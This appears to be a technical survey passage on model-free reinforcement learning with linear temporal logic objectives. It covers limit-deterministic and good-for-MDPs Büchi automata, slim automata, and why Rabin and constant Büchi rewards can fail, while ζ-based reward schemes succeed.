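The automaton just described is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA). Its states are divided into an initial part and an accepting part, which contains all the accepting states. Once the automaton enters the accepting part, it never leaves, and each letter leads to exactly one next state. In the version Bozkurt and colleagues use, the initial part is also deterministic except for ε-moves, which lead to the accepting part without reading a letter. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis introduced the class, building on work by Vardi, to decide whether an MDP satisfies a formula with probability 1.

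*Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*, by Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, constructs LDBAs directly from the formula. A choice in the initial part is a guess about which G-subformulas will eventually be true, and the accepting part checks the guess. For FG a, the only such subformula is G a, so the agent only has to decide when to guess that a will hold from then on.

The worst-case size of an LDBA is doubly exponential, as it is for a DRA, and *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) cites a matching lower bound. Sickert and colleagues point out that LDBAs can be much smaller than DRAs in practice. Sickert and Křetínský use that difference in *MoChiBA* to speed up the model checker PRISM, because the size of the product limits the analysis. For formulas with no U inside a G, a translation by Kini and Viswanathan produces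 an LDBA of only singly exponential size, and they later extended this result to a larger fragment.

### ε-actions and committing too early

In the product, each ε-move of the automaton becomes an ε-action that the agent can choose like any other. Bozkurt and colleagues define the environment's own actions as in the product with a deterministic automaton. If the automaton has an ε-move from q to q′, the ε-action for q′ leads from (s, q) to (s, q′) with probability 1. The automaton changes state without reading a label, and the robot stays where it is. Hahn and colleagues use a related product in which every action is a pair (x, q′) of an environment action x and the next automaton state q′.

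Bozkurt and colleagues illustrate ε-actions with FG a ∨ FG b. An LDBA for this formula can look like this when exactly one of the two letters holds at each step:

| State | reads a | reads b | ε-moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ (start) | q₀ | q₀ | ε₁ to q₁, ε₂ to q₂ |
| q₁, **accepting** | q₁ | trap | none |
| q₂, **accepting** | trap | q₂ | none |
| trap | trap | trap | none |

Their MDP has a state s₀ with label a and a state s₁ with label b. The action β leads from s₀ to s₁, where the agent remains. Any run that uses β produces the word a b b b …, which satisfies FG b. Whether the product accepts the run depends on when the agent chooses ε₂.

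| Move | ε₂ before β | ε₂ after β |
|---|---|---|
| start | (s₀, q₀) | (s₀, q₀) |
| 1 | ε₂ leads to (s₀, q₂) | β reads a and leads to (s₁, q₀) |
| 2 | β reads a and leads to (s₁, trap) | ε₂ leads to (s₁, q₂) |
| afterwards | reads b in the trap forever | reads b in q₂ forever, **accepting** |

An agent that commits too early fails on the product even though it behaves correctly in the environment. Bozkurt and colleagues argue that this does not affect the best policy, because there is always another policy that produces the same paths and commits in time. It does affect learning, because the agent cannot correct a wrong guess until the next episode. The training software must therefore reset the automaton regularly.

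Early commitments are also common at the start of training, when the agent explores at random. Suppose the patrol robot must satisfy FG a ∨ FG b and picks uniformly among its four commands and two ε-actions. It commits with probability 1/3 at each choice, so it has a (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 per cent, chance of still being uncommitted after ten choices. Most episodes will end in the trap before the robot has seen much of the grid.

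Bozkurt and colleagues' robot nevertheless learned to wait before taking an ε-action. Its task was (FG a ∨ FG b) ∧ G ¬c, which the program Rabinizer 4 translated into an LDBA with 4 states, giving a product with 80. After 100,000 episodes of 100 steps each, the learned policy took an ε-action only once the robot had entered a cell it could not leave, and chose the one that matched the cell's label. A more complicated task, in which a robot checks on a baby and alerts an adult if the baby wakes, gave an LDBA with 47 states and a product with 940.

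### Good-for-MDPs automata

Hahn and colleagues ask which nondeterministic automata are safe to use. They call an automaton good for MDPs if PSyn equals PSem in every finite MDP. All deterministic automata qualify, as do the LDBAs that the usual constructions produce, but some other LDBAs do not. *On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova, 2022) gives an automaton that accepts just two words, a a a a … and a b b b …. On the first letter it must enter either a state that can read only a's or one that can read only b's. All later moves are deterministic, so it meets the definition of an LDBA. Suppose a process emits one a, then either b's forever, with probability 2/3, or a's forever. PSem is then 1, but PSyn is only 2/3, because the agent must choose a state before it sees which letter will repeat. An LDBA from the standard constructions would let the agent wait until it has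 seen that letter.

Waiting helps because runs on a finite MDP settle in end components. Take an automaton for GF a ∨ GF b with a waiting state, from which the agent can move to a state that accepts on a's or to one that accepts on b's. The agent waits until the run has settled, checks which letter recurs in that end component, and moves to the matching state. An opponent who controlled the letters could defeat this strategy by producing a's until the agent commits to a, and only b's from then on. Automata that remain usable against such an opponent are called good for games. Every automaton that is good for games is good for MDPs, but the converse fails, and the weaker requirement for MDPs allows the simple Büchi condition to cover every LTL formula.

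Two automata for the same language can differ in this property. Hahn and colleagues (2022) compare a nondeterministic and a deterministic automaton for "infinitely many g's or infinitely many b's", which every infinite word over the alphabet {g, b} satisfies. On the same random process, the product with the nondeterministic automaton has no accepting end component, so its PSyn is 0, while the product with the deterministic automaton has a PSyn of 1.

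Schewe and colleagues give an exponential-time procedure for deciding whether an automaton is good for MDPs. They also prove the problem PSPACE-hard, so a fast general test is unlikely. It is enough to check the automaton on Markov chains, which are MDPs without choices, that satisfy the specification with probability 1. Finding the smallest good-for-MDPs automaton for a language is also PSPACE-hard, even if the question is only whether two states are enough.

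An automaton is semantically deterministic if none of its choices rules out a continuation that it could have accepted before choosing. Schewe and colleagues cite a theorem that all such Büchi automata are good for MDPs. Not every formula has one, however. The argument that FG a has no deterministic Büchi automaton also rules out a semantically deterministic one, because the run can still reach another accepting transition after each inserted letter. Every Büchi automaton for FG a therefore has some choice that can be irrecoverable.

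### Simulation

Hahn and colleagues show that an automaton A is good for MDPs by comparing it with an automaton B already known to be good for MDPs. The comparison is a game between a spoiler, who moves through B, and a duplicator, who moves through A. In each round, the spoiler picks a letter and a transition for it in B, and the duplicator answers with a transition in A for the same letter. The duplicator wins if the run in A is accepting or the run in B is not. A simulates B if the duplicator can always win.

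If A simulates B, both have the same language, and B is good for MDPs, then A is also good for MDPs. Given an optimal policy for the product with B, the duplicator's strategy translates each of B's transitions into one of A's, and A's run is accepting whenever B's is. An agent can follow this strategy because it uses only the past, so A's PSyn is at least B's, which equals PSem. A's PSyn also cannot exceed PSem, so the two are equal. Programs that shrink an automaton while preserving simulation therefore also preserve the property of being good for MDPs.

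The ordinary game is stricter than necessary. For GF a ∨ GF b, the spoiler can win by playing like the opponent above, although the automaton is good for MDPs. Hahn and colleagues therefore add a rule that reflects end components, requiring the spoiler to announce at some point that her run has settled and to reveal something about what will recur. Full information would make the game too large to solve, so they implemented two weak versions. In one, she names a single accepting transition that she will repeat forever. In the other, the duplicator can also replace the named transition with a later accepting one.

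They tried the method on 1,000 random formulas with four propositions each. ltl2tgba, from the widely used LTL and automata library Spot, translated each formula into a Büchi automaton with a single accepting set. Their own software then built an LDBA from it and tested whether the first automaton simulated the LDBA, with a ten-minute limit.

| Result | Formulas |
|---|---|
| Automaton already deterministic | 315 |
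| Ordinary simulation succeeded | 103 |
| Simulation with one named transition succeeded | 11 |
| Simulation with replacement succeeded | 1 |
| No simulation found | 501 |
| Timeout | 69 |

Hahn and colleagues call the property "quite frequent", but outside the deterministic cases they established it for 115 of 685 automata, about one in six. The true share may be higher, because a failed simulation does not show that an automaton is unsuitable.

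For those 115 formulas, Spot's automata had 15.21 states on average and the LDBAs from Owl's ltl2ldba had 46.35. These averages exaggerate Spot's advantage, because its automaton was smaller for only about 24 per cent of the formulas. The two programs often gave the same size, and the mean ratio of Spot's size to Owl's was 1.03, slightly in Owl's favour. A few very large LDBAs must account for most of the difference in averages. The experiment used Spot 2.7 and a 2019 version of Owl, and Spot's documentation has since reached version 2.16.2.

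### How much space the freedom saves

Schewe and Tang measure how much larger each restriction on nondeterminism can make an automaton in the worst case. One example is the language of words over 0, 1 and $ in which, infinitely often, the nth letter before a $ is a 1. A good-for-MDPs automaton can recognize it with n + 2 states. At each 1, the agent can guess that a $ will come exactly n letters later, and a wrong guess sends the automaton back to its start. Once the run has settled in an end component where the pattern recurs, an agent that keeps guessing is right infinitely often with probability 1. The coin automaton would also be harmless if the agent could try again after a wrong guess.

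A deterministic automaton cannot guess, so it has to keep track of recent letters. Schewe and colleagues show that it needs at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states. For n = 10, that is 512 states, compared with 12 for the automaton that can guess. An automaton that is good for games needs at least the square root of the deterministic number, so its size also grows exponentially.

If the pattern must occur before the first $, the agent has only one chance to guess correctly. A general nondeterministic automaton needs just n + 2 states for this language, but every good-for-MDPs automaton needs at least 2ⁿ. Translating a general Büchi automaton into a good-for-MDPs one can therefore increase the number of states exponentially.

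### Slim automata

The standard conversion of a Büchi automaton with n states into an LDBA tracks the set of states the original could be in. To enter the accepting part, the agent picks any non-empty subset of that set, so with n = 10 there can be 1,023 choices. A learner works forwards and has to try these subsets, whereas a model checker finds the right one as it works backwards from the accepting end components.

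Hahn and colleagues designed slim automata for this situation. They have at most two successors for each state and letter. A state is a pair (S, S′), where S contains the states the original automaton could be in, and S′ contains those it could have reached through an accepting transition since the last reset. Each letter allows one or both of these moves:

1. Update both sets. If S′ has become equal to S, reset S′ to the empty set and count the transition as accepting.
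2. Update S′, provided that the result is not empty, make it the new S, discard everything else, and count the transition as accepting.

Each of the original automaton's n states is outside S, in S only, or in both sets, so a slim automaton has at most 3ⁿ states. Hahn and colleagues prove that it simulates the standard LDBA and accepts the same language, which makes it good for MDPs. Building a good-for-MDPs Büchi automaton from the formula takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, even if the automaton is slim.

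Applied to the automaton for FG a, with w for "waiting" and c for "committed", the construction gives four states:

| State | reads a | reads no a |
|---|---|---|
| ({w}, ∅), start | ({w, c}, ∅) | ({w}, ∅) |
| ({w, c}, ∅) | ({w, c}, {c}), or ({c}, ∅) **accepting** | ({w}, ∅) |
| ({w, c}, {c}) | ({w, c}, {c}), or ({c}, ∅) **accepting** | ({w}, ∅) |
| ({c}, ∅) | ({c}, ∅) **accepting** | run ends |

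The agent has to see two a's in a row before it can commit, because S′ stays empty until the original automaton could have taken an accepting transition.

### What makes an automaton easy to learn with

All good-for-MDPs automata for a formula give the same best satisfaction probability, but a learner may find the best policy with one and miss it with another. Hahn and colleagues identify few successors, cautiousness and forgiveness as properties that affect learning. They tested each on small models with fixed learning settings.

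The "milk" model tests how the number of successors affects learning. A counter b starts at 12 and drops by 1 at each step until it reaches 0. The environment has only one action, so the agent just has to learn how to move the automaton. The specification requires that one of five conditions eventually hold forever: b > 0, b > 1, b > 2, b > 3 or b = 0. (The paper has "and" between the conditions, but b > 0 and b = 0 exclude each other, so "or" must be intended.) Only b = 0 can hold forever, but the other four hold for most of the countdown. If a random agent chose at each step between waiting and five possible commitments, it would wait 12 times in a row with probability 6⁻¹², or less than one in two billion. With two options at each step, the probability would be 2⁻¹², or 1 in 4,096. The agent learned the optimal policy with the slim automaton and failed with the LDBA, even though the slim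 automaton had 275 states and the LDBA had 7.

An automaton is more cautious if it offers fewer chances to choose wrongly on the same input. The "oddChocolates" model has five piles of 12 chocolates, and each action takes one chocolate from a pile, or changes nothing if the pile is empty. The total number remaining must eventually stay odd forever. To achieve this, the agent has to empty a pile and, once the total is odd, keep choosing that pile. Until then the total alternates between even and odd, and the usual 3-state LDBA lets the agent commit prematurely at every odd total. The slim automaton requires two odd totals in a row, which can only happen after the agent has drawn from an empty pile. The agent reliably learned an optimal policy with this 4-state automaton, but not with the smaller LDBA.

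Forgiveness means that the agent can correct a wrong choice. For FG x ∨ GF y, a typical LDBA makes the agent choose irrevocably which half of the formula will come true. Hahn and colleagues built an automaton by hand in which the agent can try for FG x and still succeed through GF y if y keeps returning. The slim automaton for this formula lets the agent switch only from GF y to FG x. In a model with misleading labels early on, the slim automaton's results fell between those of the typical LDBA and the handmade automaton.

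Hahn and colleagues also compared the three types on a cart that must balance a pole, with the task (FG x ∨ GF y) ∧ G safe. On the left two-thirds of the track, the label alternates between x and y at each step. The right third always has label y, but crossing the barrier in front of it fails with probability 1/3. The LDBA and the hand-made automaton had 4 states each, and the slim one had 8. They conclude from the learning curves that the choice of automaton matters, but each curve averages only three runs. Each of the smaller models was built to bring out one property, so these models show that the effects exist but not how often they occur. At the time, no program produced forgiving automata.

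### Choosing one

The simplest approach is to generate a Büchi automaton with Spot first. If it is deterministic, as it was for 315 of the 1,000 random formulas, the agent has no nondeterministic choices to learn, and no other automaton is needed. Otherwise, an LDBA from Owl or Rabinizer is safe and easy to obtain. If the agent keeps committing too early, a slim automaton may help, although it makes the product larger. In the table, n is the number of states in the Büchi automaton that a construction starts from.

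| Automaton | Where to get it | Size | Choices for the agent | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic Büchi | Spot's ltl2tgba | often small, but does not exist for formulas such as FG a | none | any scheme for the Büchi condition |
| Deterministic Rabin | Rabinizer 4, Owl | up to doubly exponential in the formula | none | direct rewards can fail, so convert to Büchi first |
| Limit-deterministic Büchi | Owl's ltl2ldba, Rabinizer 4 | up to doubly exponential, singly exponential for some fragments | when to commit and to what, with up to 2ⁿ − 1 options in the standard construction | any scheme for the Büchi condition |
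| Slim | Hahn and colleagues' construction, applied to Spot's output | up to 3ⁿ | at most two successors per letter | any scheme for the Büchi condition |
| Other Büchi, shown good for MDPs by simulation | Spot's ltl2tgba and a simulation check | n | varies, sometimes forgiving | any scheme for the Büchi condition |
| Nondeterministic Büchi, unchecked | Spot's ltl2tgba | up to singly exponential in the formula | may require knowledge of the future | none safely, since the product can hide good policies |

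## Why paying directly for acceptance fails

The obvious reward copies the automaton's acceptance condition. With a Rabin automaton, the agent receives a positive reward for green and a negative one for red. With a Büchi automaton, it receives a fixed reward for every accepting transition. Researchers have proposed both designs, but under either one the agent can learn a policy that often violates the formula, even when another policy satisfies it with probability 1.

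### Rewards for green, penalties for red

Sadigh and colleagues define a separate reward function for each pair of the Rabin automaton, each giving 0 to states that are neither green nor red. The agent learns one policy per pair, and the designer then checks which policies satisfy the formula with probability 1. According to their theorem, if any policy does so, then for at least one pair, a large enough penalty and a discount factor close enough to 1 will make the learner find such a policy. They also conjecture that suitable rewards would maximise the satisfaction probability when it cannot reach 1.

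Hahn and colleagues refuted the theorem with a grid of four cells:

```
         column 0   column 1
row 0    start      g₀
row 1    g₁         b
```

The robot can rest, which leaves it in place, or go. "Go" moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The task is to settle at g₀ or at g₁ and never to enter b:

(FG g₀ ∨ FG g₁) ∧ G ¬b.

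The solution is to go once and then rest. Both neighbours of the start are good, so this policy has satisfaction probability 1.

The Rabin automaton has one pair for g₀ and one for g₁. For the g₀ pair, a step is green if the robot is at g₀ and has never entered b, and red otherwise. Let R be the reward for green and K the penalty for red.

| Cell | Correct action | Reward per step, g₀ pair | Learned action, g₀ pair | Reward per step, g₁ pair | Learned action, g₁ pair |
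|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | go | −K | go | −K | go |
| g₀ | rest | R | rest | −K | go |
| g₁ | rest | −K | go | R | rest |
| b, and any cell after b | any | −K | any | −K | any |

With the g₀ pair, the learner chooses the wrong action at g₁. Resting there satisfies the formula but incurs a penalty of K at every step forever. Going returns the robot to the start with probability 1 − p, which gives it another chance to reach g₀. Otherwise the robot enters b, where it incurs the same penalty forever. Going therefore has a higher expected return for every K, R and discount factor.

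Let x be the probability that this policy ends at g₀. From the start, the robot reaches g₀ directly with probability p, or gets to g₁ and back to the start with probability (1 − p)². So x = p + (1 − p)²x, which gives x = 1/(2 − p). The same calculation for the g₁ pair gives 1/(1 + p). At p = 1/2 both policies satisfy the formula with probability 2/3, and for every p strictly between 0 and 1 both probabilities are less than 1.

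The proof relies on a false proposition, which Sadigh and colleagues state without proof. According to this proposition, a policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 only if a single pair fits every recurrent class, meaning every set of states in which its runs can settle. In the four-cell grid, the correct policy settles at g₀ on some runs and at g₁ on others, and each outcome needs its own pair. Their two case studies, the patrol grid and a traffic network with 11,840 product states, could not have exposed the error because both automata had only one pair. In the traffic network, the learned controller "empirically often" satisfied the formula. Hiromoto and Ushio extended the method in 2015, but Hahn and colleagues report that the extension can also miss the best policy.

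### Why no better assignment exists

Adding the two reward functions would fix the problem in the four-cell grid. The robot would earn R − K per step at g₀ and at g₁ and −2K everywhere else, so it would stay at whichever good cell it reached first. But *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) shows that no assignment of rewards works for every Rabin automaton if the reward depends only on the automaton's moves and not on any additional memory. This holds even if the size of the rewards, the discount factor and other parameters depend on the MDP.

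The idea is to invert the reward. An example is the negation of a patrol task, FG ¬a ∨ FG ¬b, which requires the robot to eventually stop visiting a or eventually stop visiting b. With marks on transitions, a Rabin automaton for this formula needs only one state and two pairs. One pair marks a red and everything else green, and the other does the same for b. The robot moves in a corridor of three cells, with a at the west end, b at the east end and an unlabelled cell between them. It chooses a direction in the middle cell and always returns there from either end.

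Suppose that some discounted reward ranks all policies by their satisfaction probabilities. Then maximising the negated reward gives a policy with the lowest satisfaction probability. In the corridor this probability is 0, which the robot achieves by visiting both ends forever. But every discounted reward, including the negated one, has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless. Because the automaton has one state, such a policy has a single command for the gap. The robot therefore always goes west or always goes east, which satisfies the formula with probability 1. This contradicts the minimum of 0, so no such reward exists.

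The same argument applies to other Rabin automata whose complement, a Streett condition, requires memory on the product. In these cases, an optimal memoryless policy for the Rabin condition still exists, but no reward of this kind reliably leads a learner to it.

Turning the reward upside down assumes that it ranks bad policies correctly as well as good ones. A designer could settle for less. A reward scheme is faithful if, in each finite MDP, some setting of its parameters makes every reward-optimal policy maximise the satisfaction probability. A short calculation rules this out too. Let W be the return from always going west, starting in the gap, and E the return from always going east. A robot that alternates, starting with west, has the return

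(W + γ²E) / (1 + γ²).

This is a weighted average of W and E, so it cannot be lower than both. Now suppose a random first move takes the robot to one of two buildings. In one, it can visit only a forever or alternate, and in the other, it can visit only b forever or alternate. In at least one building, alternating yields at least as much reward as the choice that satisfies the formula. Whatever the parameters are, some reward-optimal policy therefore alternates there and violates the formula.

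Hahn and colleagues turn this into a test on the sets of automaton states that a run can visit infinitely often. A reward without extra memory requires that combining accepting sets never gives a rejecting set, and that combining rejecting sets never gives an accepting one. Rabin conditions always meet the second requirement but can fail the first. In the corridor example, a alone is accepted and b alone is accepted, but the two together are rejected. Büchi and parity conditions meet both requirements, and rewards for them exist. A Rabin condition with a single pair also meets both.

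Converting the Rabin automaton to a Büchi automaton solves this problem by adding memory. Converting it to a parity automaton also works but can multiply its size by a factorial. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses LDBAs instead, citing the 2022 result when it calls translating Rabin conditions into rewards "difficult, if not impossible". That wording is slightly too broad, because the theorem doesn't cover automata with a single pair.

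### A fixed reward for every acceptance

A Büchi condition has no red states, which suggests paying 1 for each accepting transition and using one discount factor throughout. Hahn and colleagues describe a choice that this design gets wrong. Suppose that the agent can take one of two routes:

- Route A satisfies the formula with probability 1. It reaches an accepting state at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on.
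- Route B leads at step 1 to an accepting state with a self-loop, with probability 0.5, and otherwise to a trap.

Route A is worth γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + γ³⁰ + …, or γ¹⁰/(1 − γ¹⁰). Route B is worth 0.5(γ + γ² + γ³ + …), or 0.5γ/(1 − γ).

| γ | Value of A | Value of B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 4.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 9.46 | 49.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.999 | 99.45 | 499.50 | 0.20 |

The ratio rises with γ but never exceeds 0.2, so no discount factor makes the agent choose A. This limit is the ratio of the average rewards per step, 0.1 for route A and 0.5 for route B. When γ is close enough to 1, the agent prefers the policy with the higher average. The reward measures how often acceptance occurs, but the formula requires only that it keep occurring forever. Even if route B succeeded only once in nine attempts, the agent would still prefer it. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant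 doesn't change this preference, because it scales both values by the same factor.

Hahn and colleagues also give a small grid example of the same fault. One action satisfies the formula with probability 1, but the learner chooses a second action if the second has a chance greater than 1/2 of reaching a permanently green cell.

According to Bozkurt and colleagues, the first LDBA-based reward scheme can fail in a similar way when the product contains non-accepting components. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) describes the LDBA scheme as a constant reward with a constant discount factor, and lists both it and the Rabin reward as flawed.

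With γ close to 1, a penalty above 0.8 per step in the trap would fix the two-route example by making route A the better choice. But an agent can also fail without the automaton entering a trap. Suppose the formula is just GF g, and the unlucky half of the runs on route B end in an unlabelled cell with no exit. In that cell the automaton reads the empty label at every step, as it does on nine steps out of ten along route A. A penalty of c for each step without g gives route A an average reward of 0.1 − 0.9c per step and route B an average of 0.5 − 0.5c. Route B's average is higher by 0.4 + 0.4c, so a larger penalty makes the problem worse.

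The dead end is a rejecting end component without red states, and it makes the theorem of Sadigh and colleagues fail even for a single pair. In their proof, they consider a state from which a supposedly optimal policy never reaches a green state, and argue that the satisfying policy would earn more from there. But no policy can earn anything in the dead end. The satisfying policy does better only because it never goes there, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

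### Where the simple rewards do work

The constant Büchi reward is safe if the agent can reach an accepting transition from every state of the product. For any discount factor between 0 and 1, a policy that settled in a component without one would not be optimal, because its return from there would be 0 while another policy's would be positive. The argument applies to a patrol robot that must keep visiting a and b forever in a grid without c. An LDBA often violates the condition even in a harmless environment, because committing too early can lead to a trap.

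The design also works for tasks such as F a, where every transition after success is accepting. All successful runs then take accepting transitions equally often in the long run, so the average reward equals the satisfaction probability, and a discount factor close enough to 1 gives the right policy.

Suppose the automaton has one pair and some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. The reward of Sadigh and colleagues then works if an agent that can no longer guarantee success can never stay forever among states that aren't red. Under this condition, a large enough penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain by risking failure, and a discount factor close to 1 keeps it from postponing success forever. The patrol task meets the condition if the trap is red. The robot can idle in a corner without seeing red, but it can still leave and resume its patrol, which earns more reward.

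*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2020) removes this extra condition for a single pair by replacing the penalty with heavier discounting. It keeps Rabin automata because its agent faces an opponent, and LDBAs are generally unsuitable for games. Green states give a small reward of 1 − γ_B, and red states give none. The discount factor is lowest in red states (γ_C), higher in green states (γ_B) and highest everywhere else (γ). All three approach 1, but 1 − γ shrinks much faster than 1 − γ_B, which shrinks much faster than 1 − γ_C.

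A visit to a red state thus removes a far larger share of the future return than a visit to a green state can add. The return tends to 0 if red states recur forever, however often the agent visits green ones, and to 1 if red states stop and green states recur, however rarely. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the expected return approaches the probability of satisfying the pair, whatever strategies the agent and its opponent use.

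When the automaton's acceptance condition has k pairs, one method builds a larger game from k copies of the original, in which the agent has to satisfy only one pair. An optimal strategy for the larger game guarantees only a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the formula.

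## Reward schemes that track a Büchi condition

If every accepting transition earns a fixed reward, the agent can earn more by taking such transitions more often. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn and colleagues remove this incentive by letting each accepting transition end the run.

### Ending the run in success

One construction adds a success state t to the product and uses a number ζ (zeta) strictly between 0 and 1. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, the run ends in t with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as before. The agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching t and nothing otherwise, so a policy's expected undiscounted return is its probability of reaching t. This can differ from the policy's probability of satisfying the Büchi condition in the original product.

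The training software needs no knowledge of the MDP to do this. Hahn and colleagues describe an interpreter between the automaton and the learner that tosses a biased coin at every accepting transition. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) interprets the toss as a guess about whether accepting transitions will continue forever. After a single accepting transition, the software has probability 1 − ζ of predicting that they will. When ζ is larger, it usually waits for more of them.

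After k accepting transitions, the run has ended in success with probability 1 − ζᵏ. A run that keeps taking them therefore ends in success with probability 1, however far apart they are. In the earlier choice between two routes, route A reaches t with probability 1, and route B reaches it with probability 0.5 because it enters a trap half the time. The agent now prefers route A for every ζ.

### Why the reduction works

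Under a deterministic memoryless policy on the product, a run almost surely settles in an end component and takes each of that component's transitions infinitely often. If one of these transitions is accepting, the run reaches t with probability 1. If none is, the run can reach t only through accepting transitions taken before it settles.

The success probability p is therefore at least the satisfaction probability a. The excess comes from runs that take a few accepting transitions and would then have settled in a rejecting component. If f is the expected number of accepting transitions before settling, the excess is at most (1 − ζ)f, because each of them ends the run with probability 1 − ζ:

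a ≤ p ≤ a + (1 − ζ)f.

In a finite MDP, f is finite, so p approaches a as ζ approaches 1. There are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so if some are not optimal, the best satisfaction probability exceeds the next best by some δ > 0. Let f_max be the largest f of any such policy. If (1 − ζ)f_max < δ, every suboptimal policy has a success probability below the best satisfaction probability, while every optimal policy has one at least that high.

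This proves that every finite MDP has a threshold below 1 such that, for every ζ above it, a policy that maximises the success probability also maximises the satisfaction probability. Hahn and colleagues later call this result the limit reachability theorem. It implies that the reward is faithful if the automaton is good for MDPs.

If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every ζ strictly between 0 and 1 gives a correct policy, so no threshold is necessary. The satisfying policy reaches t with probability 1, so every optimal policy must do so too. A policy that might settle in a rejecting component cannot. With positive probability it enters the component after some finite number k of accepting transitions, and with probability ζᵏ none of those transitions has ended the run. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses a stronger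 form of this fact, that the deterministic memoryless policies that reach t with probability 1 are exactly those that satisfy the formula with probability 1.

### A threshold that the learner does not know

If no policy can satisfy the formula with probability 1, a small ζ can make the agent prefer a policy that never satisfies it. Suppose one policy takes exactly three accepting transitions and then fails, while another satisfies the formula with probability 0.8 and takes no accepting transitions on its failing runs. The first has a success probability of 1 − ζ³, and the second has 0.8 for every ζ.

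| ζ | Three acceptances, then failure | Satisfies the formula with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| 0.585 | 0.800 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.657 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.271 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.030 | 0.8 |

The order is right only if ζ³ > 0.2, so ζ must exceed about 0.585. With f_max = 3 and δ = 0.8, the condition from the proof requires ζ > 0.733, which is safe but stricter than necessary.

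The threshold rises as the policies' satisfaction probabilities get closer. If the first policy satisfied the formula with probability 0.79 and took three accepting transitions before failing on the remaining runs, ζ would have to exceed about 0.984. The threshold also rises with the number of accepting transitions before failure. At ζ = 0.99, a policy that takes 161 of them and then fails still has a higher value than the policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0.8. Both the gap and the number of transitions depend on the MDP, so a model-free learner cannot compute the threshold. It also cannot tell from the learned value that ζ is too low. At ζ = 0.5, that value would be 0.875 for a policy whose satisfaction probability is 0.

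Even when every ζ is correct in theory, a small one can fail in practice. Hahn and colleagues tested this on a model called "deferred", in which the agent makes a single choice between two chains of states. The first chain has accepting transitions throughout but ends in a rejecting component, while the second has none until it reaches an accepting component. The second chain has a success probability of 1 and the first always has less, but the difference can be tiny. After 20 accepting transitions at ζ = 0.5, the first chain would have a success probability of 0.999999.

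They ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state, for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each value of ζ. For small ζ, its estimates for the two choices were equal. Their program, Mungojerrie, picks at random among actions with equal estimates, so the policy satisfied the formula with probability 0.5. As ζ increased, this probability jumped to 1. The estimated success probability of the wrong choice kept falling and reached the true value of 0 at ζ = 0.9999.

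Mungojerrie chooses at random among the best actions because some have exactly equal values. Suppose a product has one state with two actions, an accepting loop and a non-accepting loop. Without discounting, both have a value of 1, because the agent can still take the accepting loop after the non-accepting one. But an agent that always picks the non-accepting loop never satisfies the formula. Random choice avoids this, as does a discount factor below 1, which lowers the value of taking the non-accepting loop first.

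Hahn and colleagues used this method on 21 models. It solved the four-cell grid on which the Rabin rewards of Sadigh and colleagues fail. However, the experiments provide little evidence about the threshold, because 19 of the 21 models had a best satisfaction probability of 1.

### Paying before the run ends

A large ζ makes the reward rare. A full round of the patrol grid needs eight successful moves, which take ten steps on average, and ends with one accepting transition. At ζ = 0.99 the run continues for an average of 100 rounds, or about 1,000 steps. In a 200-step episode, a perfect patroller takes about 20 accepting transitions and has only an 18 per cent chance of receiving any reward.

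Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, keep the coin but pay 1 at every accepting transition until the run stops, including the transition that stops it. Let N be the number of accepting transitions in a run. The run can reach t only once, and it does so at the kth accepting transition with probability 1 − ζ, provided that it gets that far. Therefore

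P(success) = (1 − ζ)P(N ≥ 1) + (1 − ζ)P(N ≥ 2) + (1 − ζ)P(N ≥ 3) + …

The probabilities P(N ≥ 1), P(N ≥ 2), … add up to the expected value of N, which is also the expected total reward. So the success probability is the expected total reward times 1 − ζ.

At ζ = 0.5, the policy that fails after three acceptances has an expected total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, and the policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0.8 has one of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Multiplying these totals by 1 − ζ = 0.5 gives 0.875 and 0.8. Because 1 − ζ is the same for every policy, the new reward ranks all policies exactly as the old one did. It has the same threshold and guarantee, but the agent gets feedback after its first round.

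The total varies widely from run to run. For a robot that patrols forever at ζ = 0.99, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is almost as large. Hahn and colleagues remove this variation, which comes entirely from the coin, by averaging over the tosses in advance. A coin toss no longer ends the run, and an accepting transition preceded by i others gives a reward of ζⁱ, the probability that the run would still have been going. A run with n accepting transitions receives (1 − ζⁿ)/(1 − ζ), and one with infinitely many receives exactly 1/(1 − ζ). If the patrolling robot makes 20 accepting transitions in its episode, its total is now always 18.2.

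The software can avoid counting past acceptances by giving a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and then multiplying all later rewards by ζ. Other transitions apply no discount. Bozkurt and colleagues had already proposed a related reward with two discount factors, γ and γ_B, which *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) still uses. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* proves that suitable parameters exist for each product, which is the same form of guarantee as the ζ theorem.

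### How the rewards affect Q-learning

Later in 2020, Hahn, Perez and colleagues, in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, examined what happens when Q-learning maximises these rewards. After action x leads from state s to s′ with reward r, Q-learning updates its estimate by

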